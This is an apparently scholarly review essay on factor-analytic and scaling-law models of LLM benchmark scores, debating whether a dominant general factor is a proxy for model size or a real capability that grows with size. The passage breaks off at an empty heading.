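B is the table of scores, with a row for each subtask and a column for each LLM. L contains the loadings (Λ in the notation used above), and E contains the errors. The list w has one coefficient for each of the five capabilities, and log n contains each LLM's log size.

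Taken literally, this equation gives an LLM with n parameters the capabilities w₁ log n through w₅ log n. All five are multiples of log n, so any two LLMs with 7 billion parameters would have identical capabilities, and each capability could only rank LLMs by size or by size in reverse. No latent variable would be left to estimate, because the product of L and w is one slope per subtask, as in 19 separate regressions on log size. If the errors are independent, subtasks would also be uncorrelated among LLMs of the same size, whereas Kearns found an average correlation of 0.48 after subtracting the effect of size.

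Below the equation, Kearns does mention a residual in the capabilities, but he attributes it to E. E cannot supply it, because it consists of a separate error for each subtask, and separate errors cannot make an LLM better than its size predicts on several subtasks at once. That requires a disturbance in the capabilities themselves:

f = γ log n + ζ

y = Λf + ε

These are the equations from the defense of pure measurement, with log n in place of x and γ in place of Kearns's w.

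The encyclopedia entry *Multiple Indicator Models* gives an example of how the disturbance differs from the error. Income predicts life satisfaction imperfectly, partly because researchers measure both imperfectly (the error, ε) and partly because life satisfaction has other causes, such as physical health (the disturbance, ζ).

The mistake is probably only in the notation, because Kearns's results indicate that the model he fitted did contain disturbances. Size explained between 38% and 55% of the variance in scores on each of the three largest factors. If the scores were just multiples of log size, it would have explained 100%. The estimated capabilities also fitted held-out subtasks more closely than size alone did, which multiples of log size could not have done.

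### One LLM in numbers

As an invented example, suppose an LLM has 14 billion parameters, in a sample where the average log size corresponds to 7 billion and the standard deviation of log size is 1. Its standardized log size is log 2, or 0.69. If γ is 0.6 for one capability and 0.4 for another, size contributes 0.42 to the first and 0.28 to the second.

The developers trained this LLM on a great deal of computer code and very little fiction, so it is better at the first capability and worse at the second than expected for its size. Disturbances of 0.90 and −0.50 represent these differences. Adding them to the contributions of size gives capabilities of 1.32 and −0.22.

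Now take a subtask with four options, which loads on the capabilities at 0.7 and 0.3. The capabilities contribute 0.7 × 1.32 + 0.3 × (−0.22) = 0.86. With an error of −0.06, perhaps from an awkward prompt, the transformed score is 0.80. If α is 1 and β is 0, the accuracy is

0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−0.80)) = 0.77

Kearns's transformation converts an accuracy of 77% back to 0.80. Without the disturbances, the expected accuracy would have been about 69% for this and every other LLM with 14 billion parameters.

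A researcher begins with only the sizes and the scores. The software uses their covariances across all the LLMs to estimate the loadings, γ, and the variances of the disturbances and errors. It can then estimate each LLM's capabilities.

### A MIMIC model

Statisticians call this structure a MIMIC ("multiple indicators, multiple causes") model. Jöreskog and Goldberger (1975) showed how to estimate such a model by maximum likelihood when it has one latent variable. In one of their examples, the latent variable was social participation, its causes were income, occupation and education, and its indicators included church attendance, memberships and friends seen. Abraham and Ledolter (1979), in *A note on the multiple indicator-multiple cause model with several latent variables*, extended the method to more than one latent variable. Kearns needs this extension because his model has five latent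 capabilities, though it has only one cause.

Kearns describes his model as a type of structural equation model, the broader class that includes MIMIC models, so the structure was about fifty years old when he applied it to LLMs. He added log model size as the cause and used the corrected logit to link the model to benchmark scaling laws.

Including size in the model also lets researchers test whether size affects scores only through the capabilities, as both Kearns and the defenders of pure measurement assume. If it does, the covariances of log size with the 19 subtasks must equal Λγ times the variance of log size. Because the loadings must also reproduce the correlations among the subtasks, only the five coefficients in γ are left to account for the 19 covariances. If size also affected some subtasks directly, the model would usually fail to fit those covariances, which would increase chi-square.

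### Data and design

Kearns's data come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had results for 4,576 LLMs of 64 architectures when it stopped taking submissions in March 2025. He dropped 181 LLMs with missing results, after finding no relationship between whether results were missing and an LLM's size, publication date or overall performance. Unlike Ilić and Gignac, he does not report removing near-duplicates. Many of the remaining 4,395 LLMs may therefore be slight variations of one another, and the sample may contain less independent information than the number of LLMs suggests.

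BIG-Bench Hard originally had 23 tasks, chosen because no LLM had yet outperformed the average human rater on them. The leaderboard lacked complete results for four and had split two others by difficulty. Kearns recombined those two, which left 19 tasks. All are multiple choice, and the leaderboard counts the option to which an LLM assigns the highest probability as its answer, so no LLM can lose marks by failing to answer. This removes one source of error but makes the tasks more alike in format than those in a mixed set of benchmarks.

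Kearns used the five factors that parallel analysis had indicated for the raw scores, although it narrowly supported a sixth after he subtracted the effect of size. He fitted four exploratory models:

| Scores | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracies | y = Λf + ε | y = Λf + ε, with f = γ log n + ζ |
| Transformed accuracies | y′ = Λf + ε | y′ = Λf + ε, with f = γ log n + ζ |

Models in the same row differ only in whether they include size, and models in the same column differ only in whether the relationship between capabilities and accuracy is linear or logistic. The top left and bottom right models differ in both ways, so any difference in their results could come from either.

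In a second experiment, which tested prediction, Kearns held out one subtask at a time and estimated capabilities from the other 18. He estimated how scores on the held-out subtask depended on those capabilities using the LLMs in the bottom 80% on that subtask, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. For comparison, he made the same predictions from principal components, following Ruan and colleagues, and from size alone.

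Kearns concludes that leaving model size out of a factor model leads researchers to mistake scale for a capability, and that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. He claims no causal interpretation for his own model, but concludes that it describes the scores more parsimoniously than an ordinary factor model and predicts unseen subtasks more accurately than principal components do.

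## The view that size is one of several upstream causes

Parameter count is the only upstream variable in Kearns's model, so the model predicts the same capabilities for any two LLMs with the same number of parameters. Llama 3 8B is barely larger than Llama 2 7B, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Training it took more than eight times as much compute, nearly as much as training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Several research groups accept that capabilities depend on upstream variables but deny that parameter count alone is enough. They add training data, model family, and who built or modified the LLM.

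In Kearns's equation, f = γ log n + ζ, the upstream causes other than size are all part of the disturbance ζ. Adding them to the equation as separate terms does not change the loadings, provided they affect the scores only through the capabilities, though it can change the coefficient γ. Kearns's model assumes that ζ is uncorrelated with size, but if developers train their larger LLMs on more data, γ will include part of the effect of the data.

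### A separate line for each family

In Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, the upstream variable is training compute, C, and each model family has its own relationship to it:

f = α_family + β_family log C

The capabilities f are principal components of benchmark scores. For 77 base LLMs from 21 families, the leading component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the top three for about 97%. Within a family, the leading component rose almost linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9.

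That R² is weaker evidence of linearity than it looks, because families typically come in only three to five sizes. Suppose a family has three LLMs, equally spaced in log compute, and a capability rises by 1 from the smallest to the middle one and by 2 from the middle one to the largest. The growth is clearly not linear, but a straight-line fit still has an R² of 0.96.

The equation lets Ruan and colleagues convert between families by expressing an LLM's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 LLM would have needed to match it. If tenfold compute raises a capability by 1 in the Llama 2 family, then an LLM that scores 0.5 above a Llama 2 LLM of equal compute matches a Llama 2 LLM with 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much compute.

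Ruan and colleagues also fitted their law to the 47 LLMs with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and used it to predict how the 30 larger ones would do on tasks such as unscrambling words. The components predicted these scores much better than compute did. Ruan and colleagues suggest that compute did badly because it is not comparable across families. This is plausible, but the components had an advantage that no upstream variable could have, because they come from the same LLMs' scores on other benchmarks. The test therefore shows that compute leaves something out, but not that the missing factor is family.

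The main drawback of this approach is the number of coefficients. It needs a slope and an intercept for each combination of 21 families and three capabilities, which makes 126 coefficients for 77 LLMs. A researcher with only one LLM from a new family cannot estimate that family's line.

### Family as efficiency

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced this freedom by letting only the intercept vary between families. They also split compute into size, s, and training tokens, t:

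f = α_family + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ log s log t

Each latent skill has its own equation of this form, with three β coefficients that are the same for every family. The form comes from economics, where researchers compare firms by how much each produces from the same labor and capital. Here the inputs are parameters and tokens, the output is a skill, and α_family is the family's efficiency. It covers everything else the family's models share, such as the quality of their training data.

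Because the slopes are shared, one LLM is enough to estimate a new family's efficiency. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks and 30 families, or 53 if instruction-tuned versions count separately. From the test family, they included only the smallest LLM when fitting the model, then predicted the larger ones' scores. Predicting scores through a few skills gave errors similar to or lower than predicting each benchmark separately from size and tokens. On some benchmarks, a version with no family term did about as well.

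Of the three skills, reasoning, which included mathematics, depended mainly on size, while knowledge depended heavily on both size and tokens. Instruction following also depended on both, but the difference between an LLM and its instruction-tuned version was much larger than the differences due to size and tokens. When the researchers fitted two skills instead of three, instruction following mixed with the other skills, and when they fitted four, it no longer depended on both size and tokens.

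Cai and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Sloth*, use the same equation, which they write compactly as θ = α_family + βᵀx. They treat the family efficiencies as random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. They fitted the model to 285 LLMs from 170 families and settled on four skills, each tied to an anchor benchmark. Their coefficients apply to natural logarithms, with size in billions of parameters and tokens in trillions:

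| Skill and anchor benchmark | Log size | Log tokens | Size ratio equal to one standard deviation of family efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.43 | 0.77 | 10 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.19 | 0.32 | about 190 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.84 | 0.38 | 3.3 |
| Logic and language (BIG-Bench Hard) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 4.6 |

The last column is calculated from the size coefficients. For mathematics, e^(1/0.43) is about 10, so an LLM from a family one standard deviation above average should match an LLM ten times its size from an average family, if both had 1 trillion training tokens. The figure for instruction following is very imprecise because the standard error of its size coefficient is 0.055. Even so, size is clearly a poor guide to instruction following and a fairly good one to common sense.

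The table also shows how much γ could change if a model leaves out tokens. If log tokens rise by 0.5 for each unit of log size across a sample, a regression of the mathematics skill on log size alone would give a size coefficient of 0.43 + 0.5 × 0.77, or about 0.82, ignoring the small interaction term. That is nearly twice the coefficient for size at a fixed number of tokens.

Mathematics depends mainly on size in *Sloth* but more on tokens in Cai and colleagues' analysis. Part of the reason may be that *Sloth* combines mathematics with logic puzzles and science questions in a single skill. The two papers also estimate α_family differently, which may contribute to the disagreement. *Sloth* gives every family a free intercept, so its slopes come from comparisons within families. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens at all three sizes, so comparing its models provides no information about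 the separate effect of tokens. Cai and colleagues assume that efficiency is unrelated to size and tokens, which lets them use differences between families as well. If the families with the most tokens also tend to have better data and training methods, their token coefficient will be too high.

Cai and colleagues' model predicted well for LLMs from families whose smaller members were in the data, with nearly all the observed scores falling within the 95% prediction intervals. They leave family-specific slopes to future work, so they currently assume that doubling an LLM's size adds the same amount to a skill in every family trained on the same number of tokens.

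### Contributors and architectures

Anyone could submit an LLM to the Open LLM Leaderboard, so its entries differ in who modified them as well as who originally trained them. Hardy and colleagues used 4,287 submissions, up to March 13, 2025, to estimate how much each of these differences matters. They classified each submission by architecture (the base design and its generation), contributor (the Hugging Face account, subdivided by whether the LLM and its base are still available) and deployment (features such as chat tuning, merging and numerical precision).

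They then divided the variance of the scores on six benchmarks among these groupings:

| Source of variance | Size left out | Size included |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% | 46.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Deployment | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Combinations of these | 27.3% | 27.4% |
| Residual | 15.0% | 11.3% |

The figures in the right-hand column are shares of the variance that remains after the average effect of size is accounted for. The benchmark share mostly reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks. If the benchmark share were excluded, the contributor's share in the left-hand column would be about 15% and the architecture's about 7%.

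Contributor had a larger share than architecture in every version of the analysis, including those with coarser or finer categories. But the lead is uncertain. It shrinks to 1.5 percentage points when size is included, and in a Bayesian version without size, the 95% intervals overlap, at 3% to 13% for contributor and 2% to 10% for architecture. Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the contributor share as the effect of a person. It combines data, tuning methods, documentation habits and anything else that submissions from one account have in common.

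In the last stage of their analysis, they put size and these other variables upstream of latent capabilities, which are the general factor and the six benchmark-specific factors of their bifactor structure. Each capability depends on log size, deployment, a random effect for the contributor and a residual. This is the same basic structure as Kearns's model, with more upstream variables and different factors. A tenfold increase in size raised the general factor by 1.05, while most of the benchmark-specific factors changed much less. After size and deployment, the contributor accounted for only about 3% of the variance in latent ability. Controlling for contributor and deployment also strengthened the relationship between size and the general factor, so in these data the other upstream variables had partly hidden the effect of size.

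### How stable the effect of size is

Hardy and colleagues report two reliabilities for the slope of performance on log size, 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for the general factor. These measure different kinds of stability, so the difference between them does not show that scaling is erratic on benchmarks but nearly uniform for the underlying capability.

For raw scores, the researchers let the slope vary between benchmarks, architectures, contributors, deployments and their combinations. The reliability is

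R = β² / (β² + variance of the slope)

where β is the average slope. A value of 0.53 means that the slope's standard deviation is 94% of its average. If slopes followed a normal distribution, about one in seven would be negative.

The formula for the general factor looks the same, but the researchers calculated the variance from several hundred refits, each using a different random selection of questions. The 0.97 therefore mainly shows that the slope hardly depends on which questions they drew. The slope could still differ greatly between architectures. Hardy and colleagues say that the two reliabilities are "not directly exchangeable."

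Their other results allow a rough comparison. Differences between benchmarks, alone or in combination with other groupings, account for 53% of the variance in the raw-score slopes. A general factor would remove most of this benchmark variance, since it summarizes all the benchmarks at once. Removing all of it raises the reliability from 0.53 to about 0.70. Considerable variation remains between architectures, contributors and deployments, which favors the family-specific slopes of Ruan and colleagues.

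### Copies of the same base LLM

Most entries on the leaderboard are modified versions of other LLMs. A fine-tune is a base LLM with some additional training, and a merge combines the weights of several LLMs, often with the same base. Both inherit the base's size, training data and most of its abilities. If 50 people fine-tune Llama 3 8B, the leaderboard gains 50 rows but very little new information about how 8-billion-parameter LLMs compare with larger ones. Hardy and colleagues call this problem pseudo-replication.

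A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of its size. If n LLMs come in groups of m, and the members of a group correlate at ρ after accounting for size, the effective number of independent LLMs is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, traced 770 leaderboard entries to 211 base LLMs, an average of 3.6 entries per base. With a ρ of 0.9, those entries would give about as much information about the effect of size as 230 independent LLMs, and a standard error that ignored the grouping would be just over half the correct size. The problem is likely to be worse in the full leaderboard data that Kearns used, which could have many more descendants per base.

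Copies can also distort the factors. If a popular base LLM is good at logic puzzles and bad at wordplay, hundreds of models derived from it with the same profile will lower the correlation between the two kinds of task. An exploratory analysis may then separate the two kinds of task into two factors that mostly reflect one company's choice of training data.

None of the remedies is complete. Ilić and Gignac deleted near-duplicates, which also discarded real differences between fine-tunes. Hardy and colleagues included contributor effects in their latent regression, but these group LLMs by the account that uploaded them, so two people's fine-tunes of the same base still count as separate evidence. Cai and colleagues count a base LLM and its instruction-tuned version as two independent families, although the two share all their pretraining. Ruan and colleagues avoided most of the problem in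 their main analysis by using only base LLMs, but this left them with a much smaller sample.

### Compute, developer and time

Mertens and colleagues used a regression instead of a factor model. Their data cover 809 LLMs released between October 2022 and March 2025. The outcome is the log-odds of a right answer on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, and the predictors are log training compute, release period and developer. Ten companies each have their own term, and the remaining developers fall into three groups.

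A Shapley decomposition divided the explained variance among the predictors by averaging how much each one adds over all the orders in which they could enter the regression. In the full sample, compute accounted for 32% of the variance, developer and release period together accounted for about 21%, mostly due to developer, and 47% remained unexplained. Among 122 LLMs from major developers, compute's share rose to 45%. Across all the samples, developer's share ranged from 14% to 34% and release period's from 3% to 10%.

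The coefficients are easier to interpret as multiples of compute. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 30% to 49%. Microsoft got as much out of its compute as small developers would have got from 60 times as much, and DeepSeek as much as they would have got from 2.3 times as much. The change from the first period to the last was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Among LLMs from the same developer, after adjusting for release period, the one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th.

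This last result seems to conflict with the equations in *Sloth* and in Cai and colleagues' paper, which give identical skills to any two LLMs with the same family, size and number of training tokens. However, a developer can have several families, so some of the 41-fold difference could be between families. Some of it could also be specific to MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues use only one benchmark, so they cannot separate differences in capability from error in the way a factor model does.

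They also report that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Unlike the variance shares, this figure comes from adding up the parts of the predicted score for the best LLM in a given period. From Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, to GPT-4.5, which scored 85%, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute grew by a factor of about 5,000, which would have added 2.9 by itself. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer added 0.3. These gains were offset by 1.3 because GPT-4.5 fell further below what its developer and compute would suggest than Llama 2 did. The compute for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, but compute was still the main contributor at the frontier when the researchers dropped all such estimates.

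Away from the frontier, by contrast, the compute that major developers needed to reach a score of 15% fell by a factor of 50, and developer and shared progress contributed about equally to the savings. An upstream variable can therefore explain most of the rise in the best scores but still poorly predict the differences among hundreds of ordinary LLMs, which make up most of the data for factor models.

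### What to use as the measure of scale

On some tasks, parameter count predicts performance better than other candidate causes do. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 LLMs short stories in which a character may not know that someone has moved an object. They predicted each LLM's accuracy from log size, log training tokens and whether it had instruction tuning. Only size was a significant predictor, with accuracy rising by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The three predictors together explained 44% of the variance in accuracy. But the LLMs came from five families, and training tokens vary mostly between families, so a real effect of tokens would have been hard to detect.

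Compute takes both size and tokens into account, but since C is roughly 6st, a model that uses log C gives log size and log tokens the same coefficient. Cai and colleagues estimated unequal coefficients for two of their four skills, with mathematics depending more on tokens and common sense more on size. For a budget of 1.6 × 10²² operations, their model predicts the best mathematics performance with 0.18 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and the best common-sense performance with 18 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens. These are not realistic training plans, because an equation that is almost linear in the logarithms will usually favor an extreme, and both results are at a limit that the researchers set. But they show how different two LLMs with the same compute can be. Entering size and tokens separately is safer when both are known.

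Token counts are often missing, however, and parameter count has become a weaker substitute for them. When developers increased size and data together, parameter count was a fair indication of total training. Many developers now train small LLMs for much longer, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B, because small LLMs are cheaper to run.

Distillation, in which developers train a small LLM to imitate the outputs of a larger one, weakens the link further. Some of the small LLM's ability comes from training that isn't counted in its size or its own compute. For example, Minitron 4B reached the 15% threshold with a fiftieth of the earlier compute in the analysis by Mertens and colleagues. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter LLM and training the result to imitate the original. The compute in the analysis corresponds to about 100 billion tokens of training for a 4-billion-parameter LLM,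 so it leaves out the compute used to train the original. Some of a developer's apparent efficiency may therefore come from compute it spent on another LLM.

Mixture-of-experts LLMs have two parameter counts, total and active, because they contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active at a time. Depending on the count, it is either one of the largest open LLMs or a medium-sized one. In the latent regression of Hardy and colleagues, mixture-of-experts LLMs scored 0.84 lower on the general factor than other LLMs of the same recorded size. Given the slope of 1.05 per tenfold increase in size, an ordinary LLM about one-sixth as large would be expected to score the same. If the recorded sizes are totals, most of the difference may come from counting inactive parameters. Neither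 count is clearly right, since the inactive experts can still store knowledge that the LLM uses for other questions.

Reasoning at inference is a harder problem because it can change performance without any change in training. Leading LLMs now write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and the same LLM can get different scores depending on how many steps it is allowed. Repeated attempts have a similar effect, even without such reasoning. Maia Polo and colleagues combined their skill estimates with a model of individual mathematics problems to predict how often an LLM would succeed at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An LLM with a 10% chance on one attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, with no change in its parameters or training.

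Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning LLMs because they had no record of the compute used at inference. When these LLMs were included, the variance shares did not change, but progress at the frontier depended less on training compute. A factor model that included such LLMs would need the inference budget as another upstream variable and a separate row for each LLM at each budget. Rows for the same LLM would be even less independent than rows for two fine-tunes of the same base.

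## Is the dominant factor model size or a capability that grows with size?

Kearns analyzed nearly the same set of LLMs as Hardy and colleagues, and both analyses found a dominant factor related to size. Kearns calls his factor an "illusory proxy for scale" and thinks the general factor reported by Ilić and Gignac is one too. Hardy and colleagues call theirs "real and stable".

The dominant factor kept appearing when Hardy and colleagues refitted their model to 400 random selections of questions, so it does not depend on a few odd questions. But a proxy for size would be just as stable, because an LLM's size is the same whichever questions it answers. Hardy and colleagues also caution that a bifactor structure can fit well without showing what its general factor is, and that in human data such structures tend to exaggerate the general factor.

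The two dominant factors may be much the same. Kearns took all his subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one of the six benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues used. In their latent regression, a tenfold increase in size predicted an increase of 1.05 in the general factor but a change of only −0.05 in the factor specific to BIG-Bench Hard. Larger LLMs therefore do better on that benchmark almost entirely because they score higher on the general factor. Whether that factor is anything more than size remains in dispute.

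### Why a correlation with size cannot decide

Suppose a researcher tests weightlifters on several lifts and extracts a factor from the results. The factor will correlate with body weight because heavier lifters tend to be stronger, but strength is still a real ability distinct from weight. If the tests instead measured how hard each person is to push over, the factor might mostly reflect weight itself. Both factors would correlate with weight, so the correlation alone can't distinguish them.

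The same two possibilities exist for LLMs. Let x be standardized log size. If the factor is only a proxy, size affects each score directly and the scores have nothing else in common:

y = κx + ε

If the factor is a capability that grows with size, then

y = λf + ε, with f = γx + ζ

A factor estimated from the scores will correlate with size whether the factor is size itself or a capability that grows with size. Even a perfect correlation would not show which it is. If every developer used the same data and methods, the disturbance ζ might be zero and size would completely determine the capability, but the capability would still be what enables an LLM to solve the problems.

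A correlation well below 1 is more informative, because it counts against the pure proxy. If size were all that the subtasks had in common, a factor based on many subtasks would follow size closely, since independent errors tend to cancel out. Suppose size explains 30% of the variance in each of 19 subtasks, which is near the middle of the range Kearns found. The share of variance in the average score that size explains, R², would then be

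19 × 0.30 / (1 + 18 × 0.30) = 0.89

Kearns reports an R² of only 0.474 between his dominant factor and model size. He concedes that this looks moderate but points out that it is close to the highest value for any single subtask, 0.52. This comparison weakens his case, because a factor that combined the influence of size from 19 subtasks should track size much more closely than any one of them does. His dominant factor must therefore reflect a good deal besides the number of parameters.

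### The reported correlations

The three studies that Kearns discusses as examples of a proxy, including his own, give these figures:

| Study | Largest factor | Its share of variance | Variance in it explained by size | Variance in other factors explained by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Comprehension | 33% of total | 49% | 24% and 26% |
| Ilić and Gignac | General ability | 66% of total | 25% to 35% | about 24% |
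| Kearns, raw scores without size | Dominant factor | 72% of common | 47% | 42% (second factor) |

The comprehension factor is the weakest example of a dominant factor. It led the next factor by only 33% to 31%, and it was not general, since its loadings were close to zero on grade-school mathematics (0.04) and a test of social bias (−0.02). Its correlation with log size was 0.70, compared with 0.49 for language modeling and 0.51 for reasoning. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 29 LLMs. The 95% interval for comprehension runs from 0.46 to 0.85, and those for the other two run from about 0.2 to just over 0.7, so the data do not clearly show that comprehension is more closely tied to size than the other capabilities.

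Individual LLMs can also score far from what their size would predict. Cohere's 6.1-billion-parameter Command beta scored 0.79 on comprehension, ahead of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at 0.69. Unlike GPT-3, Command beta was trained to follow instructions.

Ilić and Gignac say that size accounts for about 25% of the variance in their general factor. However, the factor's correlation of 0.54 with the untransformed number of parameters implies 29%, and allowing for a curve adds another 6 percentage points, so the table gives a range. The general factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, leveled off between 10 and 20 billion, and then rose slowly up to 80 billion. Ilić and Gignac concluded that characteristics other than size must also matter.

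The smaller factor, for knowledge and reading, rose sharply with size among the smaller LLMs and then stopped rising. Its correlation with size is only 0.11 because a straight line captures little of this relationship. A curve explains about 24% of the variance.

In all three studies, size is related to more than one factor. In Kearns's results, size predicted the second factor almost as well as it predicted the dominant one, even though the second factor explained only 16% of the common variance.

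### What remains after size is removed

A more direct approach is to remove the part of each score that size predicts and see whether the subtasks still correlate. The partial correlation formula gives the expected result. If two subtasks correlate at r₁₂, and their correlations with log size are r₁ₓ and r₂ₓ, the correlation that remains is

r₁₂·ₓ = (r₁₂ − r₁ₓr₂ₓ) / √[(1 − r₁ₓ²)(1 − r₂ₓ²)]

The average correlation between subtasks in Kearns's data was 0.64. If size explains 30% of the variance in each of two such subtasks, r₁ₓr₂ₓ is 0.30, and the remaining correlation is

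(0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.49

This is almost exactly the 0.48 that Kearns found after subtracting the fitted size curves. For the correlation to reach zero, size would have to explain 64% of the variance in each subtask, but it explained at most 52% in any of them.

The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 understates the role of size. In the example, size contributes 0.30 of the original 0.64, or nearly half of what the subtasks share. The remaining correlation is still high because removing size also reduces the variance of each subtask, so the 0.34 that is left is divided by a smaller variance. Kearns is therefore right that a factor model without size mixes a large size-related component into its capabilities, but size does not explain the other half of the shared variation.

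Much of that other half also lies along a single dimension. An eigenvalue measures how much variance a principal component captures, in units of one standardized subtask. When Kearns removed size, the largest eigenvalue for his 19 subtasks fell from 11.70 (62% of the variance) to 9.34 (49% of the variance in the size-adjusted scores). The 49% figure does not depend on the choice of rotation. The dimension may not be perfectly general, since a few pairs of subtasks became slightly negatively correlated.

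One reason for caution is that Kearns does not report removing modified copies of the same base LLMs. Suppose the leaderboard contained 200 fine-tunes of a good 7-billion-parameter LLM and 200 of a poor one of the same size. The good group would beat the poor group on almost every subtask, so a strong general factor would appear even though all 400 LLMs were the same size. That factor would reflect a difference between just two base LLMs. Some of the leftover correlation of 0.48 could come from such groups.

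The other reason is that parameter count is only a rough measure of scale. Suppose a better measure, "effective scale", explained 64% of the variance in every subtask and was the only thing the subtasks had in common. If log parameter count correlated with effective scale at about 0.7, it would explain about 30% of the variance in each subtask, and controlling for it would leave correlations of about 0.49 between subtasks. Kearns's results are therefore compatible with a factor that is entirely a proxy for effective scale.

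Nobody has found a measure that does this well. Training compute, for example, accounted for only 32% of the variance in the regression by Mertens and colleagues. A measure of effective scale might do better if it also included data quality, training methods and compute spent on a parent LLM. But the more of these it included, the harder it would be to distinguish from a general capability, because it would amount to a list of everything that makes an LLM good at benchmarks.

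### Does adding size remove the dominant factor?

Kearns argues that the dominant factor is illusory because it disappears from his structured capabilities model. In the factor model of raw scores that omits size, this factor explained 72% of the common variance and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. In the structured capabilities model, the largest factor explained only 41%, and the next explained 36%.

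But the structured capabilities model also uses transformed scores. Kearns gives the factor shares for three of the four models he fitted, which helps to separate the two changes:

| Scores | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 72%, 16% | not reported |
| Transformed | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor was already absent from the transformed scores before he added size, and adding size changed the shares by at most about one percentage point. The change from 72% to 41% therefore came with the transformation. Adding size to the model of raw scores would directly test whether the 72% factor remained, but he reports only measures of fit for that model.

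Adding size to the factor model should change little, because a cause that affects scores only through the capabilities leaves the loadings essentially unchanged. A dominant factor found without size should therefore remain when size is included, provided the researcher uses the same rotation.

Rotation can turn two equal factors into a dominant one and a minor one, so it may also account for some of the difference between raw and transformed scores. The transformation changes the correlations, and the same rotation rule can produce quite different axes when the correlations differ. Kearns's figures do not show how much of the fall from 72% to 41% comes from a real change in the structure of the scores and how much comes from a change in rotation.

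The new factors are also correlated with size. In the structured capabilities model, size explained 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the three largest factors. The 55% for the second factor is higher than the 47% for the supposed proxy. Without size in the model, the corresponding figures were 53%, 37% and 39%. The first two factors have probably swapped order, since their shares of the common variance are almost equal.

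In Kearns's interpretation, the first factor rises earliest with size and involves counting, simple parsing and recognizing sentiment. The second rises later and involves sarcasm, wordplay and judgments about causes. The third is high mainly in the largest LLMs and involves keeping track of several steps. This description is more useful than a single general factor, if it holds up on other benchmarks, but it does not show that the subtasks have no general component.

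When factors may correlate, a general component can move from the loadings into the correlations between factors. If size explains 38% of one factor and 55% of another, size alone would make them correlate at about √(0.38 × 0.55) = 0.46. Any correlation above that would come from something else the two capabilities share. The percentages in the table leave out the correlations between factors because they are based only on squared loadings. Kearns does not report those correlations, so the split into 41% and 36% could hide a strong general factor.

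### The general factor over time

If the general factor mainly reflects differences in scale, it should be strongest when LLMs differ mainly in scale. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* provides some evidence on this from 39 LLMs released between February 2019 and December 2025. It uses principal components and calls the leading one G. On five benchmarks, G explained 92% of the variance among seven LLMs released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released over the next six months. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% to 80%, and then to 64% among four LLMs released from September 2024 on.

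The proposed explanation is that the leading developers at first all trained ever larger LLMs on more data, so their LLMs improved on everything together. Developers then began to specialize, with mixture-of-experts designs, long chains of reasoning, tools and training focused on code. If this is right, the general factor's dominance depends partly on which LLMs are in the sample. LLMs that differ mainly in scale will produce a very dominant factor, whether that factor is a proxy for size or a capability that size improves.

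The decline is uncertain. Each percentage comes from eight LLMs or fewer, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* acknowledges that the last group, with four LLMs, is too small for a statistical test. In every group large enough to test, parallel analysis supported only one component. The average score on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When LLMs all score near the top of a benchmark, small differences and errors make up more of the remaining variance, so correlations can fall even if the capabilities have not become more specialized.

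Another analysis removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 LLMs instead of dividing the LLMs into periods. Depending on the benchmark, date alone explained from 47% (GSM8K, grade-school mathematics) to 72% (GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science) of the variance in scores. After this adjustment, all ten correlations among the five benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, and G's share fell from 90% to 77%. So the tendency of newer LLMs to be better at everything doesn't fully account for G.

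The dominant factor could still be partly size. Release date is a poor substitute for size, because developers often release large and small LLMs at the same time and their methods improve over the years. Parameter counts were available for only 13 of the 39 LLMs, too few for a useful analysis of size itself.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also argues that G conceals trade-offs between more specialized abilities. After G is subtracted from the scores of the same 19 LLMs, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, and the average is −0.24. But most of this follows from the subtraction itself. G gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each LLM's own average. Each LLM's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so an LLM above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone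 produces an average correlation of about −1/4. The positive correlations, such as 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and 0.53 between grade-school mathematics and programming, are better evidence of structure because they go against this tendency.

### A third possibility

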